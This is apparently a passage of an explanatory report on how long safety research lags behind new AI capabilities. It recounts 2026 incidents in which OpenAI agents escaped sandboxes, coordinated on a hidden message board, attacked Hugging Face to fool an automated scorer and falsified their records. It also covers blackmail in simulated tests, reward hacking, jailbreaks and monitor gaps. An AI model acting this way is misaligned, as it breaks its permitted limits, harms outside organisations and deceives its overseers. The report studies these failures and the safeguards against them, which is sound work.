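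OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a failure in a model the company used only internally. Staff told the model to post its results from a programming contest only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions were to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model's sandbox, the isolated computer it was supposed to stay in, blocked it from doing so. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent about an hour finding a way out and published the results on GitHub.

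OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from what had gone wrong. It also added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions, because each step can seem acceptable even when the result is not. When OpenAI replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing this account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its investigators discovered that other OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

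### Earlier research on misbehaving agents

Researchers had described the basic failure a decade earlier. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to hit the same targets over and over for points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites this as an early case of reward hacking, also called specification gaming. Baker and colleagues found the same kind of cheating in a reasoning model in March 2025.

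Two benchmarks from 2024 tested whether people with bad intentions could misuse agents that use tools. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) planted instructions in material such as emails to see whether an agent would obey them instead of its user. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) asked agents directly to carry out harmful tasks such as fraud, and found leading models surprisingly willing.

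Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested 16 models from several companies in simulated businesses, giving each a harmless goal and access to email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. Instructions forbidding such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it, and some models acknowledged in their reasoning that the action was unethical before taking it. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other options, and it knew of no such case in real use.

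Someone who had read this research by mid-2025 could have expected an agent to cheat for a score, follow orders it came across, and knowingly break a rule to reach its goal. All three happened in July 2026. But the experiments tested one agent at a time, so they gave little warning that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents would find one another and cooperate.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a secret code called a flag. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what its models could do.

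| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal server, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board after OpenAI rebuilds the server |
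| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |

OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after one of its teams noticed the warning signs. The people handling the July server problem did not know about the message board and accidentally erased it when they rebuilt the server. They then restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

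The victim, Hugging Face, also noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials and found out that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a presentation OpenAI gave in August.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI had improved its monitoring after the attack to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in it, so the result is better evidence that the system would catch a repeat of this incident than that it would catch something new.

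OpenAI also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls. That is a large reduction, but tens of thousands of agents took part in the July tests, and a single agent that found a way out could tell the others. The number of attackers would therefore not necessarily fall a hundredfold.

### What the agents were after

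Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most agents in the tests never found the board. The investigators counted 533 agents active on it during the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in.

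At first, the agents were thought to be after the answers to the test, and Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way.

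OpenAI's account partly reconciles the two explanations. Some agents started by looking for solutions on outside services. Later, many already had the right flag but kept going because they thought it would not be enough. It was enough, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had found the flag, so the attack gained them nothing on the test.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and those with very large computing budgets could keep trying for days. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had rewarded some of this cheating.

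One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems, but continued after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. AgentDojo had measured a similar problem in 2024, but with instructions from a human attacker rather than another agent. Other agents called the attack unethical and left the board.

At least 20% of the agents whose records the investigators examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% falsified small parts of them. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than a person, though this difference may not matter much to anyone who relies on the records.

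### How much the investigators could see

The outside investigators had an unusually large amount of data but a narrow remit. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises and later extended this to six. They received about 1,300 records of agents' work with complete chains of thought, and they did not accept payment. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked them to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. Their remit largely or entirely excluded the earlier training incidents, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the question of how training had produced the behaviour.

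The investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. It was one of the two models involved in the attack, and about 5% of the agents ran on it. The investigators caught it making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the conclusions about motive, which depend more on interpreting selected passages.

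METR has called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether a developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The joint report appeared 46 days after the break-in began, quick for a study of its size, but it could not answer the question that matters most for preventing a repeat.

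### Incidents that took longer to find

Other incidents in 2026 stayed hidden for longer. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 18 June, an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. Its developer learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September.

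| Incident | First known event | Developer learned of it | Wider disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between OpenAI's agents | 12 May | Late May, but the warning did not reach the right people | 5 August, after 12 weeks |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, after 9 days | 21 July, after 10 days |
| Anthropic's security tests | April | By 30 July | 30 July, after 3 to 4 months |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August, after 6 to 11 weeks | 10 September, after 12 weeks |

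The Hugging Face attack came to light fastest, and it was large enough for the victim to notice within days. A single agent that opens a page it shouldn't leaves much less evidence. The incidents known so far may therefore be mostly the conspicuous ones, or those that developers found by reviewing old records. OpenAI has been doing such a review since July. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

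### Pausing training

Developers had delayed or restricted releases for safety before. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for months, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. In August 2026 they held back training as well, because a model could now do damage while its developer was still building it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. Many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until staff had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

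OpenAI used the two weeks to isolate its training systems and expand its monitoring. Staff are expected to stop an activity if it triggers the most serious kind of alert and they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring is permanent, and OpenAI estimates that it requires about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

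In September, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| Developer | Work held back | Duration |
|---|---|---|
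| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| Anthropic | External hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
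| Anthropic | Pre-training of new frontier models | Six weeks, reported on 1 December |

The last entry may not belong with the others, because Anthropic said its decision to delay pre-training was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

OpenAI's two pauses were short, at two weeks and 11 days, and it still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The first pause did not make its training systems secure, since another model reached the internet about a month after the announcement. During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their sandboxes. They found previously unknown flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. It says it found no easy way agents could have reached the internet while hiding from its monitors.

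On 22 October, two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, also reported several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

The pauses brought lasting changes. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI said that frontier training should have no live internet access for now. Before July, the company had relied on a controlled connection that agents learned to misuse.

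#### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also worse about continuing tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

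OpenAI said this model was not among those whose training it had paused. Sam Altman said cancelling the release was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. That may also be true, since few customers want an agent that misreports its own work. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model again for later versions of GPT-6.

The mitigation lag on public systems was zero for this failure because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and the model never reached customers. The tests measured whether the model stayed within its authority, and OpenAI acted on a bad result even though the previous model was already on sale.

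### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more permanent rule, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

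A developer who claims that an agent in training cannot harm outsiders needs more than a list of passed tests. The developer would have to explain why the agent is unlikely to try, why it could not get out of its sandbox if it did, and why staff would notice in time to stop it, with evidence for each step. If somebody later found a hole in the sandbox, the second step would fail, and the developer would have to stop training or show that the other two steps were sufficient.

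Bu Shuqing, a journalist at the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the proposed procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone else on the team writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the argument, and the people running the training have to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. After a serious incident, the company would publish its findings.

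Aviation and nuclear power already used safety cases when *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. That paper preceded OpenAI's proposal by almost two years, so OpenAI had an outline to work from after the attack. But Feakins and colleagues still called the debate "nascent" in March 2026, and OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make the arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that developers did not expect.

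By 18 November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that the new requirements were slowing its releases. The company's executives still hold the vetoes, and they have commercial reasons to continue. The dissenting report and auditors' access may make a weak argument harder to approve, but they don't remove that conflict of interest.

### October to December 2026

In its account of its long-running model, OpenAI had presented the incidents as support for iterative deployment, the practice of giving a system to a limited group, learning from its failures and then expanding access. In October, people who had once worked on that approach criticized it. Mowshowitz quotes Miles Brundage, who regretted having helped spread the idea. Brundage agreed that some things can be learned only from experience, but objected to companies releasing systems with flaws they already know about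 when this does not speed up learning. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon replied that if models have become too dangerous to scale much further, people learned this through iterative deployment.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned that month. He wanted AI companies to hire people with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He also thought better procedures alone would not be enough, because alignment needed new science before companies built much more capable systems. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI accepted much of the criticism and said that safety practices adequate for models in 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents.

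By late November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were questioning whether their most capable unreleased models could ever be released safely, according to an Axios report summarised by Business Standard. Some of those models had reportedly shown signs of hiding their reasoning, which would weaken the part of a safety case that relies on monitoring.

OpenAI then proposed that companies agree on shared limits on how capable their systems may become. InfoCom reports that a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and that the requirements for the first would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from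 step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI has not settled how anyone would enforce the limits.

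## What made the lag shorter or longer

The seven cases differ most in how long developers took to put a countermeasure in place. In biology, safeguards came with the first model that seemed to need them, while there is still no reliable defence against jailbreaks.

| Case | Date of jump | Lead | Discovery lag | Study lag | Mitigation lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | About 1 year (toxic text in GPT-2) | None (bias) to at most 15 months (falsehoods) | None (bias), 3 months (toxic text), 6 months (memorised text), 15 months (falsehoods) | At most 19½ months, for partial remedies; bias still open |
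| GPT-3 and human feedback | 11 June 2020 | 5 years (first post), 3 years (Atari), 9 months (GPT-2) | Unavailable | Unavailable | 7 months (early version), 19½ months (default), up to 29 months (complete method) |
| Study of jailbreaks | 30 November 2022 | 3 to 10 months | Less than a day | 2½, just under 6 or 8 months | Days, for single prompts |
| Defence against jailbreaks | 30 November 2022 | About 9 years (attacks on image recognition) | Less than a day | 14 months (shared benchmark) | Just under 30 months (partial); reliable defence still open |
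| Reasoning models | 12 September 2024 | 2½ years or 14 months | None | None (knowingly false answers), 6 months (reward hacking), at most 8 months (undisclosed hints) | At most 24 months (tool use); omitted influences still open |
| Dangerous capabilities | May 2025 (biology), February 2026 (hacking) | 20 and almost 26 months | None | 9 months (trial with novices) | None (biology); testers still get past hacking safeguards |
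| Autonomous agents | No single release; counted from 11 July 2026 | 10 years (reward hacking), about 13 months (simulated businesses) | 5 days (the attack), 10 days (who did it) | 46 days | About 5½ weeks, partial, on training systems |

The seven cases cover only five jumps, because GPT-3 and ChatGPT account for two each. Many cells hold several figures, one for each failure or study that could count. The row for agents is the hardest to compare with the rest, because its lags start at the attack on Hugging Face. They would be longer if we counted from the release of an earlier agent.

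### A method already in hand

The lag seems to have been shorter when researchers already had a method and didn't need to invent one. Researchers had been tampering with chains of thought since 2023, and within eight months of o1-preview's release they had run thorough tests on reasoning models. After GPT-3's release, Gehman and colleagues scored toxic text with an existing moderation tool and published in three months, whereas Lin and colleagues had to write 817 questions to measure falsehoods and took 15 months.

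The mitigation lags fit less well. Work on attacks against image recognition began nine years before ChatGPT but produced no dependable defence that others could reuse. OpenAI had human feedback working on GPT-2 before it released GPT-3, but customers did not get a default model that used it until 19½ months after that release. Anthropic had named the biological threshold only 20 months before it needed the safeguards, and they were ready on time. In these three cases, a longer lead went with a longer delay. That may be a coincidence, or hard problems may attract attention early and stay unsolved.

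The lag seems to depend more on how much work remained when the model was released than on how old the idea was. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had already built its classifiers and paid people to attack a prototype. OpenAI still had to collect suitable prompts and train labellers after releasing GPT-3.

Even a finished safety method helps only if it is used. OpenAI had monitors but wasn't running them on the tests that led to the July 2026 attack.

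### Access to the model

The experience with GPT-3 suggests that restricted access slows research. Few outsiders could use the model, so Carlini and colleagues studied memorised text in GPT-2 instead. The most effective way to reduce toxic text required access to GPT-3's weights, which OpenAI had not published. Outsiders also had to wait four months after the release of o1-preview for DeepSeek-R1, whose full reasoning they could read.

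ChatGPT is the main counterexample to the idea that wider access shortens the lag. Anyone could use it from the first day, but the first systematic studies of jailbreaks appeared between two and a half and eight months later. Gehman and colleagues, who were among the few researchers OpenAI had given access to GPT-3, took only three months to study its toxic text. A first study needs only one well-prepared group with access, so opening a model to millions of people may do little to speed it up. Wide access does help people discover failures, because someone among millions of users is likely to stumble on one.

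Complete access didn't guarantee discovery either, since Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, which had all its agents' records.

Publishing a model's weights can shorten the study lag because outsiders can examine the model. It can also lengthen the mitigation lag, perhaps indefinitely, because the developer cannot fix outsiders' copies.

### Failures that users can see

Problems that are easier to see are discovered sooner. ChatGPT's users could see at once whether a jailbreak had worked, and they posted the first ones the same day. The agents' attack on Hugging Face was large enough for the victim to notice within days, whereas quieter intrusions by other agents were not disclosed for about three months or longer.

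Several failures had no discovery lag because the developer found them before release. OpenAI reported GPT-3's bias in the release paper and o1-preview's knowingly false answers in its system card. When a developer tests carefully before release, it can matter less whether a failure is visible to users.

Jailbreaks have one of the longest mitigation lags in the table, even though they are the most public failure. Public attention may even have made individual prompts look like the main problem, rather than the underlying weakness they exploited.

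### Commercial benefit from the repair

InstructGPT is the best test of this cause because one round of training affected several failures in the same model. As this explanation predicts, the training helped most where customers had the most to gain, which was in following instructions. The model became much better at that, but it improved less on toxic text and not significantly on social bias.

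However, OpenAI had told labellers to put helpfulness first, so the result partly reflects that priority. Bias may also be harder to remove. Even the commercially attractive part of the fix took a year and a half to become the default.

The drawbacks of a fix may be a better guide to the length of the lag than its benefits. Anthropic deployed its classifiers after finding a way to avoid most mistaken refusals, which are probably easier to avoid in biology than in computer security. It still accepted some drawbacks for a safeguard that most customers would never notice, so commercial benefit cannot be the whole explanation.

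Profit can also work against a repair, as with looped transformers, which may save computing power at the expense of readable reasoning.

### Failures that appear only at scale

Research on GPT-3's tendency to repeat popular falsehoods appeared 15 months after the model, compared with three months for research on its toxic text. Toxic text was just as common in GPT-2, but the tendency to repeat falsehoods appeared in full only in much larger models. Cooperation among OpenAI's agents also appeared only at larger scale, because it needed many agents at once.

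Both examples show why researchers had little warning before the jump. They are weaker evidence about delays afterwards, once people can examine the large system. Investigators published their report on the agents in 46 days. Written reasoning also helped only very large models at first, but research on reasoning models still followed quickly.

The 15-month lag is therefore the only good evidence that scale slowed research after a jump, but researchers may have spent much of that time writing questions and testing them on people and models. Scale probably shortens the lead more than it lengthens the study lag.

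### Publication time

Journal delays hardly affect the table, because the study lags end at the first public version, but the lags do include time spent on analysis and writing. Shen and colleagues stopped collecting jailbreaks about three months before the end of their eight-month lag. The trial with novices ended in August 2025 and its results were published in February 2026, so about two thirds of its nine-month lag came after the experiment.

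A developer can avoid this delay by doing the safety work before release, as OpenAI did with o1-preview. Developers can also fix a product without waiting for outside papers, so publication time accounts for little of the lag in the mitigation column.

*Frontier Lag*, the September 2026 audit of academic evaluations, offers broader evidence on publication time and access. It covers medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and a mix of other subjects, but not safety research as such. A keyword search found 112,303 candidate papers from January 2022 onwards. A language model screened their titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 that had tested at least one named language model on a practical task.

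The audit measures how far behind the frontier each paper was, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. For each paper,

gap = score of the best public model on the test date − score of the best model in the paper

Among the 12,668 papers the audit could score, the median gap between the model tested and the best model available was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 17% tested the best model. About one paper in ten has a gap of exactly 12.63 points, which is the gap for a paper that tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was the best model available.

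The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year (95% confidence interval: 3.75 to 4.45). The frontier was rising by about 12.5 points a year, so the models in the papers were improving roughly two thirds as fast.

#### How dates affect the gap

In principle, publication time should not affect this gap, because the comparison is with the best model on the day of the test. But only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the auditors could read gave a test date. For the rest, the auditors assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They chose 180 days because it was close to the median time from submission to publication.

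Suppose a team tests the best available model in January 2025 and publishes in January 2026. The audit assumes a test in July 2025, and any better model released between January and July counts against the team. Part of the publication delay then looks like a failure to use the newest model. A longer assumed delay makes the measured gap smaller:

| How the test date was set | Median gap |
|---|---|
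| Day of publication, unless stated | 14.84 points |
| 180 days before publication, unless stated | 10.45 points |
| 365 days before publication, unless stated | 3.83 points |
| Only the 746 scored papers with a stated date | 3.52 points |

The last two figures are similar, as expected if many papers come out about a year after their tests. But papers that state a date are not typical. In medicine 28% of papers state one, compared with 5% in coding. There is strong evidence that academic papers lag behind the frontier, but the lag at the time of testing could be a third of the headline figure.

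The choice of each paper's main model is also uncertain. Two people who read the same 177 abstracts agreed on it only 72% of the time, so the audit always used the highest-scoring model that the paper had tested. Using each paper's weakest listed model instead raises the median to 14.01 points.

#### What the audit says about access

By 2025, anyone with a modest budget could use models much better than GPT-3.5, but 810 of the 8,775 papers in the audit from that year still had GPT-3.5 or something older as their best model. Only 174 of the 810 named that model. Most of the others wrote "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as GPT-3.5 Turbo even if the researchers may have used something newer. Interpreting "ChatGPT" by date instead lowers the overall median from 10.45 to 9.01 points.

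The median gap was 3.09 points in scientific reasoning and 12.63 in education. Researchers in both fields could buy access to the same models, so availability alone is unlikely to explain the fourfold difference. Education researchers may have had smaller budgets, relied on free versions or taken longer to publish. *Frontier Lag* does not test which of these mattered.

The audit doesn't show how long studies lagged, because it gives dates for models but not for the discovery of failures. It does support the pattern seen with ChatGPT, where researchers could use the new model immediately but still took months to produce papers about it.

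### Staff and money

According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, perhaps 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018, and six times as many did by 2025, which is growth of about 29% a year. Such a count depends heavily on who qualifies. It could easily leave out a university researcher who spends half her time on jailbreaks and never mentions catastrophe.

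*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. The model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety. The number of safety papers rose from nine (0.3%) in 2019 to 999 (8.3%) in 2026, though one of the three conferences had not yet taken place that year. Growth was especially fast between 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's release.

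*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, estimates that safety made up only about 2% of all AI research from 2018 to 2023. It uses a very broad definition of safety and counts about 45,000 articles, and the annual number roughly quadrupled over the period. Its lower figure is compatible with the conference count because it covers earlier years and far more than three conferences. In both estimates, more than nine tenths of AI research is on other subjects.

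Safety's share of company research is harder to establish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classifies company publications by title, but warns that DeepMind's index of papers is not comparable to the posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. A company may also have many people working on safeguards that it never writes about.

#### Whether more staff meant shorter lags

If the number of researchers were the main cause, the most popular topics should have the shortest lags. The conference count provides a rough test:

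| Topic | Accepted papers, 2019–2026 | Result in the seven cases |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness and red-teaming | 584 | No reliable defence against jailbreaks |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Thresholds and many tests ready in advance |
| Monitoring | 53 | A first test on the day of o1-preview's release |
| Control of untrustworthy AI systems | 9 | Agents broke out despite existing research |

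Jailbreaks and related attacks account for a quarter of the safety papers and remain unsolved, while two topics with about 2% each had useful tests much earlier. This is evidence against a simple link between the number of researchers and the speed of progress, although people may write so many papers on jailbreaks because the problem is hard. Conference papers also leave out much of the work on control and dangerous capabilities, which appears in company reports, preprints and blog posts.

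Researchers' choice of topics may matter more than their number. In the literature up to 2019, Juric and colleagues found that research on explaining AI systems' decisions was driving the field's growth, while reward hacking received little attention. Reward hacking was behind the attack on Hugging Face seven years later. Dedicated safety organisations also account for a shrinking share of the conference papers. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had a link to an organisation or funder on a list of such groups, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Researchers elsewhere may choose topics for other reasons, but their arrival makes it more likely that somebody is already working on the next problem.

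Funding has a clearer effect on the lag for expensive studies, such as the biology trial with novices or hacking tests that need unpublished software flaws. Adapting human feedback to GPT-3 depended more on people's time than on computing power, so extra funding would probably have sped up the biology trial more than the first use of human feedback.

Philanthropic funding comes largely from Open Philanthropy, which is acknowledged in 120 of the conference papers. The next most acknowledged philanthropic funder appears in 10. A change in Open Philanthropy's priorities could therefore affect which failures academics study next.

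### Whether the lag is shrinking

The study lags can be made to show either answer:

| Choice of studies | GPT-3, 2020 | ChatGPT, 2022 | o1-preview, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag seems to shrink | 15 months (falsehoods) | 8 months (jailbreaks in circulation) | 6 months (reward hacking) |
| Lag seems to grow | None (bias) | Just under 6 months (users' jailbreaks) | At most 8 months (undisclosed hints) |

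GPT-3 has four study lags, and ChatGPT and o1-preview have three each, which makes 36 combinations of one lag per model. If the upper limits are treated as exact, the lag shortens steadily from GPT-3 to o1-preview in seven combinations and lengthens steadily in six, so someone could choose accurate dates to support either trend.

A strict rule for choosing the dates would prevent this, but three jumps would still be too few to establish a trend, because three different numbers in random order would decrease from first to last one time in six. Adding the 46 days for the agents would make the decline look more convincing, but that interval starts at an attack instead of a release.

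The studies also took different amounts of work. Lin and colleagues built a benchmark from scratch, while the investigators of the July attack spent six days on OpenAI's premises and left important questions for later. A shorter lag could mean researchers have become faster, or that they now do less before publishing.

Many discovery lags were already zero, so there is little room to shorten them. Several mitigation lags have not ended, and biology is the only clear success.

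The same lag in months could matter more as models improve faster. The best model's score on Epoch's index has recently risen 12.5 points a year, which is about eight points during an eight-month study. If that rate doubled, researchers would have to finish in four months to be equally up to date.

#### A dataset that could answer the question

A useful dataset would start with a rule for choosing jumps, fixed before anyone looked at the lags. The rule might be to include every public model that raised the best score on Epoch's index by at least five points. For each model, researchers would check the same list of failures, with written standards for what counts as a first report, a systematic study and a working countermeasure. Two people would need to date each event independently, given the disagreements over something as simple as a paper's main model.

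Failures that nobody has studied would stay in the dataset as open cases. Medical statisticians handle similar data when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. At each date on which a study appears, they would calculate

share still unstudied = previous share × (1 − new studies / failures still unstudied and under observation)

Suppose there are five failures. Researchers study one after 3 months and another after 6. A third, in a model that is only 4 months old, has not been studied yet, and the last two remain unstudied after a year. The estimated share still unstudied falls to 4/5, or 80%, at 3 months. The third failure is left out of the 6-month calculation because its model is not that old yet. One of the remaining three is studied at 6 months, so the share falls to 80% × 2/3 = 53%. Averaging only the two completed lags would give 4.5 months, even though about half the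 failures take longer than 6.

To see whether research had become faster, one could compare an earlier period with a later one. A standard formula gives the number of completed studies needed, if they are split evenly between the periods:

number of studies = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 2)² ≈ 65

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The ln 2 represents a doubling of the rate at which researchers get to unstudied failures. The seven cases provide about ten first studies, several of them for the same model. Failures of the same model are not independent, so more than 65 would actually be needed.

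Some of the necessary data already exists. The conference count's data on all 2,328 safety papers is public, and the AI Incident Database records many first reports of failures. Someone would still have to add preprint dates, link each paper to a failure and find out when companies deployed their countermeasures, which they often don't announce. The databases can also change between editions. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes better data on authors' affiliations and a wider classification of research fields, so differences between its old and new figures may not reflect changes in the research.

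## Whether safety research can be done before the systems exist

Researchers disagree about how much safety work they can do before a dangerous system exists. If most of it has to wait, extra time is worth more later, when there is something to study. But if much of it can start early, waiting will leave the field short of methods and trained people when they are needed.

### The case for working late

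Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, belongs mostly to the first camp. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he expects "the great majority of effective safety work" to come from people working with systems much closer to posing a risk. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers make the most progress on a failure when they can produce it, study it and try out remedies.
2. The failures that matter most, such as a model that deceives its overseers, appear in a realistic form only in systems close to posing a risk.
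3. Most effective safety work will therefore happen once such systems exist.

In support of the first premise, Christiano argues that theory has settled little. Some researchers fear that a model could behave well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. He thinks the existing arguments make this plausible but can't raise its probability from 50% to 90%, and that only experiments will show how likely it is. He also thinks much early alignment research went into problems that would matter only if training on human judgements were far too expensive. The Atari experiments showed that such training could be cheap, and the earlier research had little to offer on the ways RLHF does fail.

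The second premise fits GPT-3's repetition of popular falsehoods and the cooperation among OpenAI's agents, which appeared fully only at scale. But reward hacking, one of Christiano's examples of what late systems will reveal, appeared in a boat-racing game in 2016. He specified "interesting forms" of it, though, and a boat going in circles gave researchers little idea of what OpenAI's agents would do to Hugging Face.

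Researchers can also induce a failure before it occurs naturally. In Anthropic's simulated businesses, models knowingly broke rules about 13 months before OpenAI's agents did so on real systems. Christiano is enthusiastic about this kind of work. Doing more of it with weaker models leaves researchers less to do later.

### What takes years to prepare

Christiano's reasons for working on RLHF in 2017 are also a good case for starting early. This is consistent with his other view, which is about a great majority of the work rather than all of it. A countermeasure needs methods, software and people with practical experience, all of which can take years to develop. If some of these remain useful as AI systems change, researchers who wait for a dangerous system will have to develop them while people are already using that system.

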